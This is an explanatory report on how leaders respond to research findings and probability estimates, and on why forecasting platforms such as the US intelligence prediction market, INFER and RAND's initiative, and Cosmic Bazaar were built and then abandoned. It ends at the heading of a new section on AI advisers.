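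## Do leaders change their minds when given evidence and probabilities?

In a controlled test with elected mayors in Brazil, research findings changed what some of their governments did. Experiments with other officials suggest that people often respond too much or too little to evidence, and that how it is presented on the page matters a good deal. Nobody has run a controlled test of whether crisis exercises change what leaders do.

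### From a research finding to a policy

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors who were due to attend a convention in 2016. They invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute talk about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The speaker described trials in which such letters had led more people to pay, and the mayors left with a printed summary.

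The researchers asked local officials 15 to 24 months after the talk whether their municipality was sending reminder letters, and 32% of municipalities in the group without invitations were. Attending the talk raised the chance by 10 percentage points, but only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the gain across everyone invited was about 4 points.

It is less clear which part of the talk worked. Some mayors may just have learned that reminder letters exist, or the talk may have drawn their attention to unpaid taxes. The talk did not affect the use of financial incentives for paying tax, another common policy, and this counts against the second explanation. No group of mayors heard the recommendation without the research, so the advice of a trusted organisation may have contributed more than the research itself. The hope of re-election doesn't seem to explain the result, because mayors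 who could not run again were as likely to adopt the letters as those who could.

Reminder letters are also among the easiest policies to adopt because they are cheap, simple and well tested. Many other tested ideas never become routine. *Bottlenecks for evidence adoption* (2024), by Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos, points to organisational inertia and to whether an idea fits what an organisation already does. If a city improves a letter it already sends, the new wording will go out again next year unless someone removes it. If the letter is new, someone has to write it, pay for it and remember to send it, however strong the evidence for it.

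### How far should a belief move?

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, the results of a study on programmes for young children. The officials could buy the results with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. They paid more for studies with large samples, but no more for studies from countries closer to Brazil's level of income. Those who learned a result moved their estimates towards it on average, though about a quarter did not change theirs.

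How far they should have moved depends on how sure they were beforehand and how precise the study was. The standard rule is

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + k \times (\text{finding} - \text{old estimate}), \qquad k = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2}$$

where $\sigma_0$ measures the official's uncertainty and $\sigma_1$ the study's imprecision. Suppose an official expects free school meals to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, with an uncertainty of 1 point, and a study finds a rise of 4. If the study's imprecision is also 1 point, $k$ is one half and the new estimate should be 3. If the imprecision is 2 points, $k$ is only one fifth and the estimate should be 2.4. An official who ignores the imprecision will give both studies the same weight.

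In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested how closely people follow this rule. They recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of school meals or cash payments to families. They then saw hypothetical study results, better or worse than they had expected, and assigned the probabilities again. Some results came with a narrow confidence interval (the range a study reports around its finding to show how imprecise it is), some with a wide one and some with none.

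The policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than the researchers, although they knew the research less well. As a group, they expected effects close to those found in 36 real studies of cash payments, so their optimism was not obviously a mistake. The researchers expected smaller effects. However, each policymaker was too sure of their own estimate.

People also gave more weight to good news. In one of the main comparisons, $k$ was 0.17 higher when the results were better than expected. But only 55% of the answers implied a weight between 0 and 1, as they should, and among those answers the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. The evidence that people neglected confidence intervals was weaker still. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six typical studies, a person with both biases would expect an effect of 4.5 points when the rule gives 4.1, and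 their range of plausible effects would be 2.2 points wide when it should be 3.2. The biases would therefore distort the estimate only modestly, and the larger problem is that they would make the person too certain of it.

Two other results make the biases look less serious. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that mayors favoured good news, though their test was not very precise. Vivalt and Coville's participants did respond sensibly to imprecise evidence when money was at stake. The researchers asked 308 of them to divide real funds between cash payments, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one randomly chosen person's allocation. Those who saw wide confidence intervals gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash payments and 5.7 points more to research.

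Vivalt and Coville found no evidence that policymakers were more biased than the researchers, so a minister would not solve the problem of bias by handing the decision to an academic.

*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), a study of American local government, is more discouraging. In November 2025, the researchers showed 1,713 city and county employees pairs of imaginary programmes and asked which, if any, they would recommend. A table described each programme by 15 features, which the researchers varied at random. The figures below show how much each change raised the chance of a recommendation.

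| Change in the description | Rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 |
| Favourable political conditions instead of unfavourable | 8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high | 5.7 |
| Existing processes make it easy to introduce, instead of hard | 5.4 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 |
| 5,000 people in the study instead of 20 | 3.2 |
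| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | 2.2 (could be chance) |

These employees found a large effect from a focus group about as impressive as one from a randomised experiment. They also rated programmes with large effects as better studied, even when the study was the same. This is dangerous because small and badly designed studies are the most likely to report large effects that later studies fail to reproduce.

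The Brazilian mayors cared about sample size, but the American employees barely did. One likely reason is that the mayors saw only two facts about each study, its size and its location, while the Americans had 15 to compare. Vivalt and Coville also found that people gave more weight to a study's precision when they saw its sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. An adviser who wants a leader to notice that a study is weak should probably say so in one plain line near the top.

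The American sample has its own weaknesses. Only 0.7% of the people emailed responded, and just 2.5% of respondents were elected officials. But the employees' questions about politics and cost were reasonable, because officials need that information to act and researchers mostly leave it out. Spohn and colleagues used an AI model to check nearly 16,000 research documents and found that fewer than 12% mentioned political context and only about 30% gave costs, while 88% described the method.

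### A thousand times the benefit, ten times the value

A leader who believes a finding still has to decide what it is worth. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked 191 officials from 22 American federal agencies to pick the highest cost at which they would support each of six imaginary programmes, from a list that ran up to $1 billion. The descriptions stated how many people each programme would reach, how long its effects would last, and whether it changed an important outcome or only an intermediate one, such as clicks on an advertisement. Toma and Bell varied these facts at random, so that one version of a programme could do up to 1,000 times as much good as another.

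The officials' valuations rose by about 0.33% for each 1% increase in impact (an elasticity of 0.33). Toma and Bell describe this as a 33% rise when impact doubles, but on the logarithmic scale they used, an exact doubling gives about 26%. At this elasticity, officials would pay only about ten times as much for a programme with 1,000 times the impact. The most sensitive quarter of officials, however, raised their valuations almost in proportion to impact, while the least sensitive quarter hardly responded to it. Officials did better on programmes in their own field.

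Toma and Bell tested two aids. One showed two versions of the same programme side by side. The other, an "impact calculator", converted each possible price into an annual cost per person helped. Suppose a health campaign reaches a million people, its advertisement gets an extra 10% of them to click, and one in 100 of those extra clickers joins an exercise group for a year. That makes 1,000 extra members (1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01). The calculator would show $1,000 per person next to a price of $1 million, and $10,000 next to $10 million. The programme description already contained all the numbers needed, but few people will do that sum in their heads.

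| | Elasticity | Implied rise in value for 1,000 times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.33 | about 10 times |
| Impact calculator | 0.53 | about 40 times |
| Side by side | 0.59 | about 60 times |
| Value in proportion to impact | 1 | 1,000 times |

Both aids worked mainly by lowering what officials would pay for weak programmes. The side-by-side page made the better version obvious, but officials still did not distinguish much between a version 10 times worse and one 1,000 times worse.

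Putting two programmes on one page had a large effect, which suggests that much of the officials' insensitivity to impact came from the difficulty of the sums. Officials may have good reasons not to value programmes in proportion to their impact, because a department's budget is limited and a new programme may have political value however many people it helps. But those reasons are unlikely to explain the effect, because putting two programmes on one page does not change an official's budget or priorities. The calculator's effect is weaker evidence, because the calculator displayed the same measure of impact that Toma and Bell used to score the answers, and some officials may have followed it.

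The aids helped officials only while they were using them. Toma and Bell randomised the order of the tasks, and officials who had already used an aid were no more sensitive to impact when they next worked without one. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* describes this as help in the moment rather than learning. By contrast, an hour of training improved the tournament forecasters' accuracy for months. A government that wants this kind of help therefore has to build it into the papers that decision-makers read, for example by requiring every submission to a minister to compare its options on one page in the same units.

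Whoever presents the evidence has some influence over the decision through the choice of units. If a programme cuts a city's eviction rate from 6% to 4.5%, an official can call that a fall of 1.5 percentage points or a fall of 25%. Spohn and colleagues found that showing the percentage change in the table raised the chance of a recommendation by more than 10 percentage points for programmes with large effects. A fixed format at least stops each department from choosing the more flattering figure.

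### Probabilities in words and in numbers

Advice about a military operation usually offers a judgement of the odds, not trial results, and intelligence agencies tend to express that judgement in words rather than numbers. Some officials defend this practice because they think a number makes a guess look scientific and could tempt a leader into rash action. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this concern with 407 students at two American military colleges, most of them officers at about the rank of colonel.

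In one hypothetical scenario, the Islamic State group was holding three American aid workers hostage. Some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound, and that if they were, special forces were "very likely" to rescue them alive. Others read that these chances were 65% and 80%. The officials then rated their support for a rescue, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

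Giving officials numbers instead of words did not make them more willing to act. Among 199 officials at one college, average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The result was less clear among 208 officials at the other college, who also read about a drone strike and aid to local forces. Across all the stories, their support for action was only 0.10 lower with numbers, which could easily be chance, but it was 0.92 lower on the version of the rescue story that both colleges used. A larger group of online participants also became more cautious when given numbers.

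Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the officials thought harder about the risks or just disliked acting on numbers. One possible explanation for their extra caution is that numbers can be multiplied. If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they are, the chance of success is 52%, little better than a coin toss. "Likely" and "very likely" sound much better than that. Extra caution doesn't always improve decisions, since a good rescue plan can fail because a leader waited.

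Officials were less accurate when they had to express their own judgments as numbers. Those at the larger college also judged the chance that each of 35 statements was true. Half of the officials gave percentages, and the other half chose from seven phrases. Those who gave percentages scored 14% worse on the Brier measure of accuracy. Their answers averaged 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 for the phrases, so using percentages added to their overconfidence. The accuracy gap depends on the number assigned to each phrase, and it shrank to between 6% and 8% under other plausible assignments. It also came mostly from the worst forecasters. Among the better half of the officials, those who used phrases and those who used percentages were about equally accurate.

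This is a reason to train the people who estimate, not to hide their numbers from the leader. Good forecasters convey less information when they have to use phrases instead of numbers. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the levels that common phrases express, and the forecasts became less accurate.

### The bin Laden estimates

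In the spring of 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might have been living. He received several estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that the leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put it at 95%. Most people at a meeting in March said about 80%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. A red team assigned to question the evidence said 30% or 40%.

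Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on roughly even odds. After the raid he told *60 Minutes* that it had been "a 55-45 situation" (KUER, 2014).

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a leader who has to choose now can always combine such estimates into one number. If the estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% seem equally believable, the chance is their average, 69%. Otherwise, the leader should give more weight to the more believable ones. The red team's 40% should get less weight, because the team's job was to be sceptical. Without it, the average is 78%. The leader has no reason here to push the average further from 50%, as the tournament formulas do, because Morell said that the advisers had all seen the same intelligence and disagreed because of their past experience. Morell's own experience included the mistaken judgement that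 Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

By this reasoning, Obama's estimate of 50% or 55% was too low. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that he may have lowered it out of caution, or defaulted to 50% because the question was confusing. They object to lowering an estimate out of caution because this confuses how likely something is with how bad it would be to get it wrong. A leader who fears a failed raid should require a higher probability of success before ordering one, without changing the estimate itself.

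A better defence of Obama's figure is that his advisers may have been overconfident. Only 55% of the statements that Friedman's officials called 80% likely were true, so if Obama's advisers were like those officials, lowering the "about 80%" he heard from most of the room to 55% was almost exactly the right correction. It would have been the wrong correction for advisers like the Canadian analysts, who were too cautious. Obama could not know which kind he had, because nobody had recorded how often this team's 80% claims came true. Bin Laden was in the compound, but we can't tell from one outcome whether 55%, 69% or 95% was the best estimate.

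The choice between probability estimates matters only if it changes the decision. A leader who first works out what odds would justify a raid can therefore often ignore most of an argument between advisers about the odds.

A leader cannot tell from a spread of estimates whether to wait. Advisers may disagree widely when there is nothing more to learn, or agree closely the day before a source reports. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to give one probability and say how far it might move within a given period, such as a month. They offer three imaginary forecasts, all starting at 70%. To see what the difference between them is worth, suppose that a raid gains 1 if bin Laden is there and loses 1.5 if he is not, so it is worth ordering if the probability that he is there is above 60%. At 70%, a raid now has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 × 1.5, or 0.25.

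| What analysts may believe in a month | Value of a raid now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% (three chances in four), 50% (one in five) or 0% (one in 20) | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Certain he is there (35%), certain he is not (15%) or still 70% (50%) | 0.25 | 0.475 |

In the first case, waiting gains nothing, because the raid would be at least worth trying whatever the president learned. In the last case, waiting almost doubles the value of the operation, before accounting for the risk that bin Laden would notice the surveillance and leave. A president who heard only "70%", or only a range from 40% to 95%, could not have told the three cases apart.

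Some people will think the quality of the evidence matters for more than the decision to wait. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser mention the example of a jury, which is supposed to want reliable evidence as well as a high probability of guilt. A leader might reasonably apply the same standard to a decision to kill people. That leader should ask separately what the estimate is based on, because neither a single probability nor a range shows this.

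### Would the same results hold for security and technology?

The Brazilian mayors were heads of government making real policy. The other participants were mostly the kind of people who brief leaders, and nearly all their choices were hypothetical. Their results are still relevant to leaders. Vivalt and Coville point out that senior policymakers often lack the time to read research and rely on briefings from officials like the ones in their study, so those officials can pass a mistake on to a minister as settled fact.

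Insensitivity to scale probably extends to decisions about AI. Toma and Bell found it in officials from many departments and in 500 members of the public, which suggests that it is a general difficulty with large numbers rather than one specific to social policy. A minister who reads on different days that a flaw in one AI model could harm 10,000 people and that a flaw in another could harm 10 million is unlikely to treat the second as 1,000 times worse. Putting the two figures on one page should help, though nobody has tested these aids on harms. A side-by-side comparison should also help with safeguards that sound alike but differ greatly in their estimated effects, such as a two-week wait before using each new model and a cap on computing power.

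The impact calculator is riskier to apply to dangers from advanced AI. In the experiment, its inputs were facts that the officials could take as given. With advanced AI, both the number of victims and the effect of a safeguard are disputed guesses. Dividing one guess by another gives a cost per life that looks precise, and a busy leader may mistake it for a measurement. About 46% of Toma and Bell's officials said the calculator made them more certain, but that added certainty is good only if the inputs are reliable enough to justify it.

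The mayors' 10-point response is a poor guide to what a briefing on AI would achieve, because their policy was cheap and several trials supported it. Holding back an AI model immediately costs a company money and meets resistance from people who have worked on the model for months, and no trials support it. The results on adoption may still be useful for designing safeguards. If officials favour what fits their existing processes, a company is more likely to adopt a new test as an extra line in a release review it already holds than as a separate procedure.

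Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser's experiment is closer to the subject, but in all its scenarios someone proposes a risky action and the alternative is to wait. In AI policy the proposed action is often the cautious one, such as blocking a release or restricting who can use a model. If probabilities make officials warier of any proposal, they could delay a safeguard as easily as a raid. If they instead make officials notice poor odds, they should help in both cases. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving officials the same probabilities and asking half whether to approve a release and half whether to block it.

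## Why have governments and companies built forecasting platforms and then abandoned them?

A probability can change a leader's mind only if it appears in something the leader reads. For ten years, American intelligence staff made about 19,000 forecasts a year on a classified prediction market, and hardly any reached a finished report. The British government and RAND later ran their own platforms. RAND's has closed, and the British one probably has too. Some people who built or studied these platforms think bureaucracies ignored a good tool, while others think the forecasts were accurate but addressed questions that no leader was asking.

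### The American prediction market

The US government first tried to build a prediction market in 2003, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed the Policy Analysis Market. DARPA quickly shut it down after a controversy about people betting on national security.

IARPA, the agency that ran the forecasting competition the Good Judgment Project won, launched the Intelligence Community Prediction Market in 2010 with an office of the Director of National Intelligence. Traders used points instead of money, to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on the market. One official interviewed for the paper guessed that finished intelligence reports had cited it 10 to 20 times in total. Even if the true number was five times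 higher, that would be no more than ten citations a year.

The prediction market needed a permanent owner because IARPA develops methods rather than running them. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took over the market but later returned it to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not their job, and the funding ran out in 2020. The Good Judgment Project's prediction polls made even less progress. Agencies shared the project's training course, but none of the people interviewed knew of any attempt to use the polls' forecasts in a finished report.

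Ciocca and colleagues list 14 American government forecasting programmes that began between 1994 and 2021, of which 11 had closed by 2022. Many of these closures were expected, because research programmes are supposed to end. The failure was that other agencies rarely adopted what the research had produced. Ciocca and colleagues partly blame the researchers, who often had no particular user in mind. They also note that officials find it harder to see what they are getting from better forecasts than from something more tangible, such as stealth technology.

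### INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative

In 2021 a senior intelligence official announced that the National Intelligence Council would try again. The new programme, INFER, opened a public website in February 2022, and two more platforms for government staff were supposed to follow that year. A University of Maryland laboratory ran INFER with the software company Cultivate Labs, using seed money from Open Philanthropy, a large donor now called Coefficient Giving. RAND took over the programme in 2024, and its announcement mentioned classified government sites only as a goal (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024).

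In May 2025, RAND was still aiming to build the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) reports 32,565 forecasts in 2024, on subjects such as Russian disinformation before Germany's election and China's ability to build chip-making tools. It describes research projects that were using the forecasts or planned to, but no decision that changed because of a forecast. Use was patchy even inside RAND. Joseph Matveyenko, the most accurate forecaster in one of its small tournaments, said in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* that he had not yet used the platform's forecasts directly, though he had applied similar methods in his own research.

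The platform has since closed. RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President* (2026), published in March, still listed it among RAND's activities, so it probably closed later that year. The RAND Forecasting Initiative website is now a read-only archive that gives no date or reason for the closure. It records 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 183,752 written explanations.

One official interviewed about the earlier market complained that readers could not interpret its probabilities without the reasoning behind them. Such explanations may be necessary to get forecasts read, but RAND's platform collected many of them and RAND still closed it.

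RAND still recommends forecasting. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes building it into techniques that analysts already use, such as red teams and scenario planning. This is less ambitious than trying to lead the world in forecasting, but probably more realistic, because American cities were more likely to keep a tested idea when it fitted something they already did.

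### Cosmic Bazaar

Britain opened its platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies used public information to give probabilities on questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date, and the site ranked them by accuracy. *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (The Economist, 2021) reports that after a year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, though only about 200 took part regularly. Its American counterpart, INFER (2023), announced that Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters by February 2023 and that the two platforms were running the same technology questions.

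American advocates saw Cosmic Bazaar as proof that a government could run a successful crowd forecasting platform. Ciocca and colleagues praised how widely officials used it. On average, the officials they interviewed gave a 74% chance that the US government would adopt such a platform within five to ten years. Ciocca and colleagues thought this optimism reflected Cosmic Bazaar's apparent success and the coming launch of INFER. The five-year mark is 2027, so the forecast could still come true, but both reasons for optimism have since weakened.

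A platform can also attract forecasters without informing ministers. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, by a former intelligence officer, notes that Cosmic Bazaar's results were not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how accurate the forecasts were or whether anyone acted on them.

It is unclear whether Cosmic Bazaar is still running. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a supplier of crowd forecasting software, which suggests that officials then wanted to continue in some form. James Newport, a former Treasury adviser who now runs the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, has since mentioned in passing that the UK closed its internal forecasting market. He does not name the market or say when it closed. He probably means Cosmic Bazaar, although it was strictly a prediction poll.

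### The Czech trials

Starting in 2022, staff from a nonprofit called Czech Priorities went to ministries and asked what they needed to know, instead of building a platform and hoping officials would visit. They worked with 15 partners, mostly Czech public institutions, on subjects such as the demand for teachers, personal insolvency and the end of COVID-19. Each partner got forecasts on two to four questions. An average of about 100 people spent three weeks forecasting and discussing them, and the partner then received a written report and a follow-up meeting.

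The organisation's best example came from just before these trials. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, widely circulated estimates were that tens of thousands of refugees would reach the Czech Republic by the end of the year. The forecasters' work led to two planning scenarios, of 300,000 and 500,000 refugees. More than 430,000 came. Several ministries used a study based on the scenarios when designing help with housing, schooling and jobs.

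This is the clearest case here of a forecast reaching people who had to act on it. It came early, differed greatly from the common view, and was included in a study about what to do. But it is only one example, chosen by the organisation that made the forecast, and nobody knows what the ministries would have done with the lower figure once the trains started arriving.

The trials had mixed results. Officials who wanted a forecast because it might be generally useful, or might support their argument, usually did nothing with it. Forecasts were more likely to be used when they fed into analysis already under way. Getting to that point took several meetings with each partner, and staff sometimes drafted officials' emails telling colleagues about the results. A partner who spent weeks on a question and then found the answer useless could end up more hostile to forecasting than before.

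The forecasters lost interest too. The number active each week fell from about 160 to about 40 over six months. The questions most useful to a ministry put people off because they were narrow and needed a lot of research. Czech Priorities therefore planned to run a tournament of short, attractive questions to find good forecasters, and to have a small panel of the best answer the ministries' questions.

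| Platform | Participants | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Community Prediction Market | 4,300 | Funding ended in 2020 |
| INFER, later the RAND Forecasting Initiative | 3,433 | Closed, probably in 2026 |
| Cosmic Bazaar | 2,000 by 2023 | Probably closed, date unknown |
| Czech trials | About 100 on a typical question | A limited trial, with a final study due in 2023 |

### What 25 insiders blamed

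Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had made or used American intelligence and knew about the forecasting projects. The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to a national security adviser, and half had spent at least 12 years in government. The researchers sorted the interviewees' answers under five possible obstacles, and one answer could count towards several.

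| Obstacle | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) |
| Leaders' lack of interest in probabilities | 14 (56%) |
| Doubts about the forecasts' accuracy, or ignorance of it | 12 (48%) |
| Difficulty of use | 2 (8%) |
| Opaque methods | 2 (8%) |

Several complaints were about bureaucratic politics. No office was responsible for getting the agencies to adopt new analytical tools, and as one interviewee put it, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". Middle managers also had little to gain from a market that gave junior and senior analysts' forecasts equal weight and kept a record of who had been wrong.

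Leaders' lack of interest in the forecasts may be partly reasonable. One interviewee said that most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. That is true of an operation that needs odds above 80%, but not of many precautions. Suppose that evacuating an embassy costs $3 million and avoids a loss of $10 million if the city falls. Evacuation is worthwhile if the chance of the city falling is above 30%, so the ambassador should stay at 20% and leave at 40%. Whether leaders are right to ignore such differences depends on the probability at which they would act, and the people running the forecasting platforms did not ask leaders what that probability was.

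Official vocabulary hides many of these differences anyway. American intelligence standards define "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%, according to Ciocca and colleagues. If a crowd's forecast rose from 57% to 79% over a month, an analyst who used the approved word for both would report no change.

The third obstacle was that some analysts saw little value in the market, partly out of ignorance and partly for reasons that may have been sound. One analyst had assumed that the people on it were bored and had no proper job. Another interviewee said analysts didn't see much added value in consulting it. The second view has some support, because Mandel reanalysed the comparison between the market and intelligence reports and found that individual analysts who had just read a report forecast marginally better than the market. Analysts who could match the market on their own had little reason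 to cite it, but a leader who couldn't tell which analysts were that good still had a reason to want it.

Most of those who complained about lack of interest wanted a senior "champion" with a budget who would ask to see the crowd's forecast. This is plausible but not very informative, because almost anything survives in a government if a powerful person insists on it. A programme that relies on a champion is also vulnerable when that person leaves. Fifteen of the 25 would go further and require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents of such a rule expected analysts to comply superficially and resent it.

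The ranking in the table is less reliable than the percentages suggest. With 25 people, the difference between 15 and 12 is too small to matter, though the gap between the top three obstacles and the bottom two is too large to be chance. The researchers found most interviewees through earlier forecasting projects or their own contacts, so they missed people who had never heard of the market, presumably the great majority of its possible readers. The main question was how to turn research projects into permanent programmes, which encourages answers about budgets and sponsors. People who have never tried a tool also rarely complain that it is hard to use. Ciocca and colleagues also report 25 interviews and share an author with this study, so the two are probably not independent evidence.

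### Company markets

Companies have also tried internal prediction markets. In 2015 the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz published a study of markets at Google, Ford and a third, unnamed company. Forecasts based on employees' trades had an average squared error as much as 25% lower than the companies' own expert forecasts. Prices in Google's market were somewhat too optimistic about the company, but the distortions tended to shrink as traders gained experience.

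A 25% cut in squared error makes the typical miss about 13% smaller. Suppose a carmaker's weekly sales forecast is usually off by 1,000 vehicles, and each vehicle of error costs $20 in storage or lost sales. An internal market that reduced the error this much would save about $2,700 a week, or $140,000 a year. But Michael Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, says an internal market normally costs at least six figures. The company has to pay for the software, the prizes, someone to keep people interested, and a lot of time spent writing questions.

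So an accurate market can still be worth less than it costs. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, Story observes that few firms have set up either one, and most of those have abandoned them. One reason is that most employees don't enjoy forecasting. Story thinks a company of 100,000 can still get enough forecasters, because it needs only the 100 or so keenest people. A company of 5,000 would have only about five such people at the same rate.

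### Accurate answers to the wrong questions

Story also distrusts the explanations in the interview study, because forecasters can comfortably blame bureaucracy, uninterested leaders and ignorance without faulting themselves. Contrary to what those explanations would lead us to expect, Story often hears from enthusiastic leaders who want to start a market. Story nearly always advises them against it.

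On this view, the main problem is that a tournament has to please its players. Players want questions with a clear answer by a fixed date, such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by the end of October. Leaders want to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do. These questions overlap a little, but organisers have to keep choosing the kind players like, or the players leave. The Czech forecasters' loss of interest in narrow policy questions fits this view well.

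A platform limited to set questions also can't alert anyone to a danger nobody has thought to ask about. During the pandemic, Story found other superforecasters' views on masks and vaccine timing very useful, but most of those views came in private briefings, group chats and Twitter posts. Story would reserve tournaments for finding good forecasters and for subjects on which employees have strong reasons to lie or are too emotional to judge well. A penalty for being wrong helps with those subjects, even if the questions are imperfect.

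Newport, who worked inside government, similarly argues in *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* that senior officials often do not know which risks to look at, so they need help finding the question before anyone refines the answer. Even a useful number may not reach a minister, because the private office or a senior colleague is likely to send back a submission containing a percentage as too technical. Some ministers Newport worked with could not read a graph properly.

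This seems to contradict Ciocca and colleagues, whose interviewees mostly said they preferred percentages to words. The two sources cover different people in different countries, and someone who says in an interview that they prefer percentages may never ask for one at work. Neither source measured what officials do with the percentages they receive.

Newport values numbers because they expose disagreement. Two people who both say "likely" may discover that their estimates are 40 points apart. People in a meeting can find this out by writing their estimates on slips of paper, without a platform. But the bin Laden estimates showed that finding the gap isn't enough. Someone still has to ask the people with the highest and lowest estimates what they know or assume that the others don't.

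Newport and Story are less independent than they appear. Newport runs the Swift Centre, and Story was promoting the Centre's briefings by expert forecasters as better than internal tournaments, so both have an interest in arguing that platforms fail and advice from forecasters works. They may be right, but nobody has yet shown that ministers act on the briefings either.

### The dispute over funding

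Much of the money for forecasting research outside government has come from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most beneficial uses of money and time. In 2026 a forecaster once ranked first on Manifold, a popular prediction site, called on these donors to stop funding forecasting. The forecaster estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on platforms, tournaments, software and research. For similar sums spent on other causes, donors could point to malaria deaths prevented, hens freed from cages and laws passed. The forecaster could find no case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision about something the donors cared about.

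The critic also suggested that donors kept funding forecasting because it is fun, suits the sort of people who join the movement, and feels productive. In the critic's view, supporters had started with a tool and then looked for problems to use it on. If forecasts were really so valuable, the critic argued, donors would mostly be paying for answers to important questions, but they had mostly paid for forecasting platforms.

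The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, replied that much of its influence was private. The institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American national security officials, but could not publish the details. Its visible influence included citations in major reports on AI and in leading newspapers. Its tournament on threats to humanity had also helped persuade Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better tests of AI systems. The chief executive thought it was fair to compare the institute with think tanks, whose effects are just as hard to trace.

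In the reply, the chief executive conceded that the effect of forecasting research was far from what they had long hoped for. They added that researchers still struggled to find people who forecast AI progress well and to match conditional forecasts to the choices leaders faced.

The public evidence favours the critic, though less strongly than the critic suggests. A citation shows that someone found a number worth quoting, but it doesn't show that the number changed a decision. In the best documented case, the invitation for proposals, the donor that was influenced was itself paying for forecasting. But advice on security is often secret, and if the private cases are as described, a public search would miss the most important ones. The institute has shown these cases to its funders, but the funders have an interest in justifying their past grants. An independent reviewer with access to the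 files could quickly settle whether the forecasts changed decisions in these cases by asking the officials and companies what they would have done without them.

Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, but it still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. It gives no reason on the fund's page, so the closure could reflect disappointment or just reorganisation. A forecasting project seeking money from the AI fund now has to compete with other work on AI risk. The institute's chief executive accepted being compared with such work as broadly right, because most of the institute's work now concerns AI.

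### What evidence would decide it?

Whether the $100 million investment would pay for itself depends on how much spending forecasts inform and how much more valuable they make it, and nobody has measured either. One participant in the dispute argued that organisations interested in forecasts spend more than $100 billion a year in total. If forecasts inform 1% of that spending and make it 1% more valuable, the gain is $10 million a year, and the investment pays for itself in ten years. If they inform 10% of the spending, with the same 1% improvement, it pays for itself in one year. If officials read the forecasts but act as they would have anyway, it never pays for itself.

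The first question is whether forecasts change decisions at all. A foundation or ministry that makes many similar decisions could ask its officials to write down a provisional choice in each case. It would then give them a pooled forecast for each option in a random half of the cases, and record the final choice in all of them. If officials changed their minds in 5% of cases without a forecast and 15% with one, about 140 cases in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. If forecasts rarely changed decisions, making them more accurate would be pointless until somebody fixed that.

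It is much harder to establish whether the changes are improvements. If forecasts raised the share of successful projects from 60% to 62%, a trial would need more than 9,000 decisions in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. No cabinet makes that many comparable decisions. A large grant-maker might over several years. It could at least check sooner whether the forecasts behind the changed decisions were accurate. One researcher in the 2026 argument knew of no randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, but was working on one.

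## Can AI systems advise leaders well?

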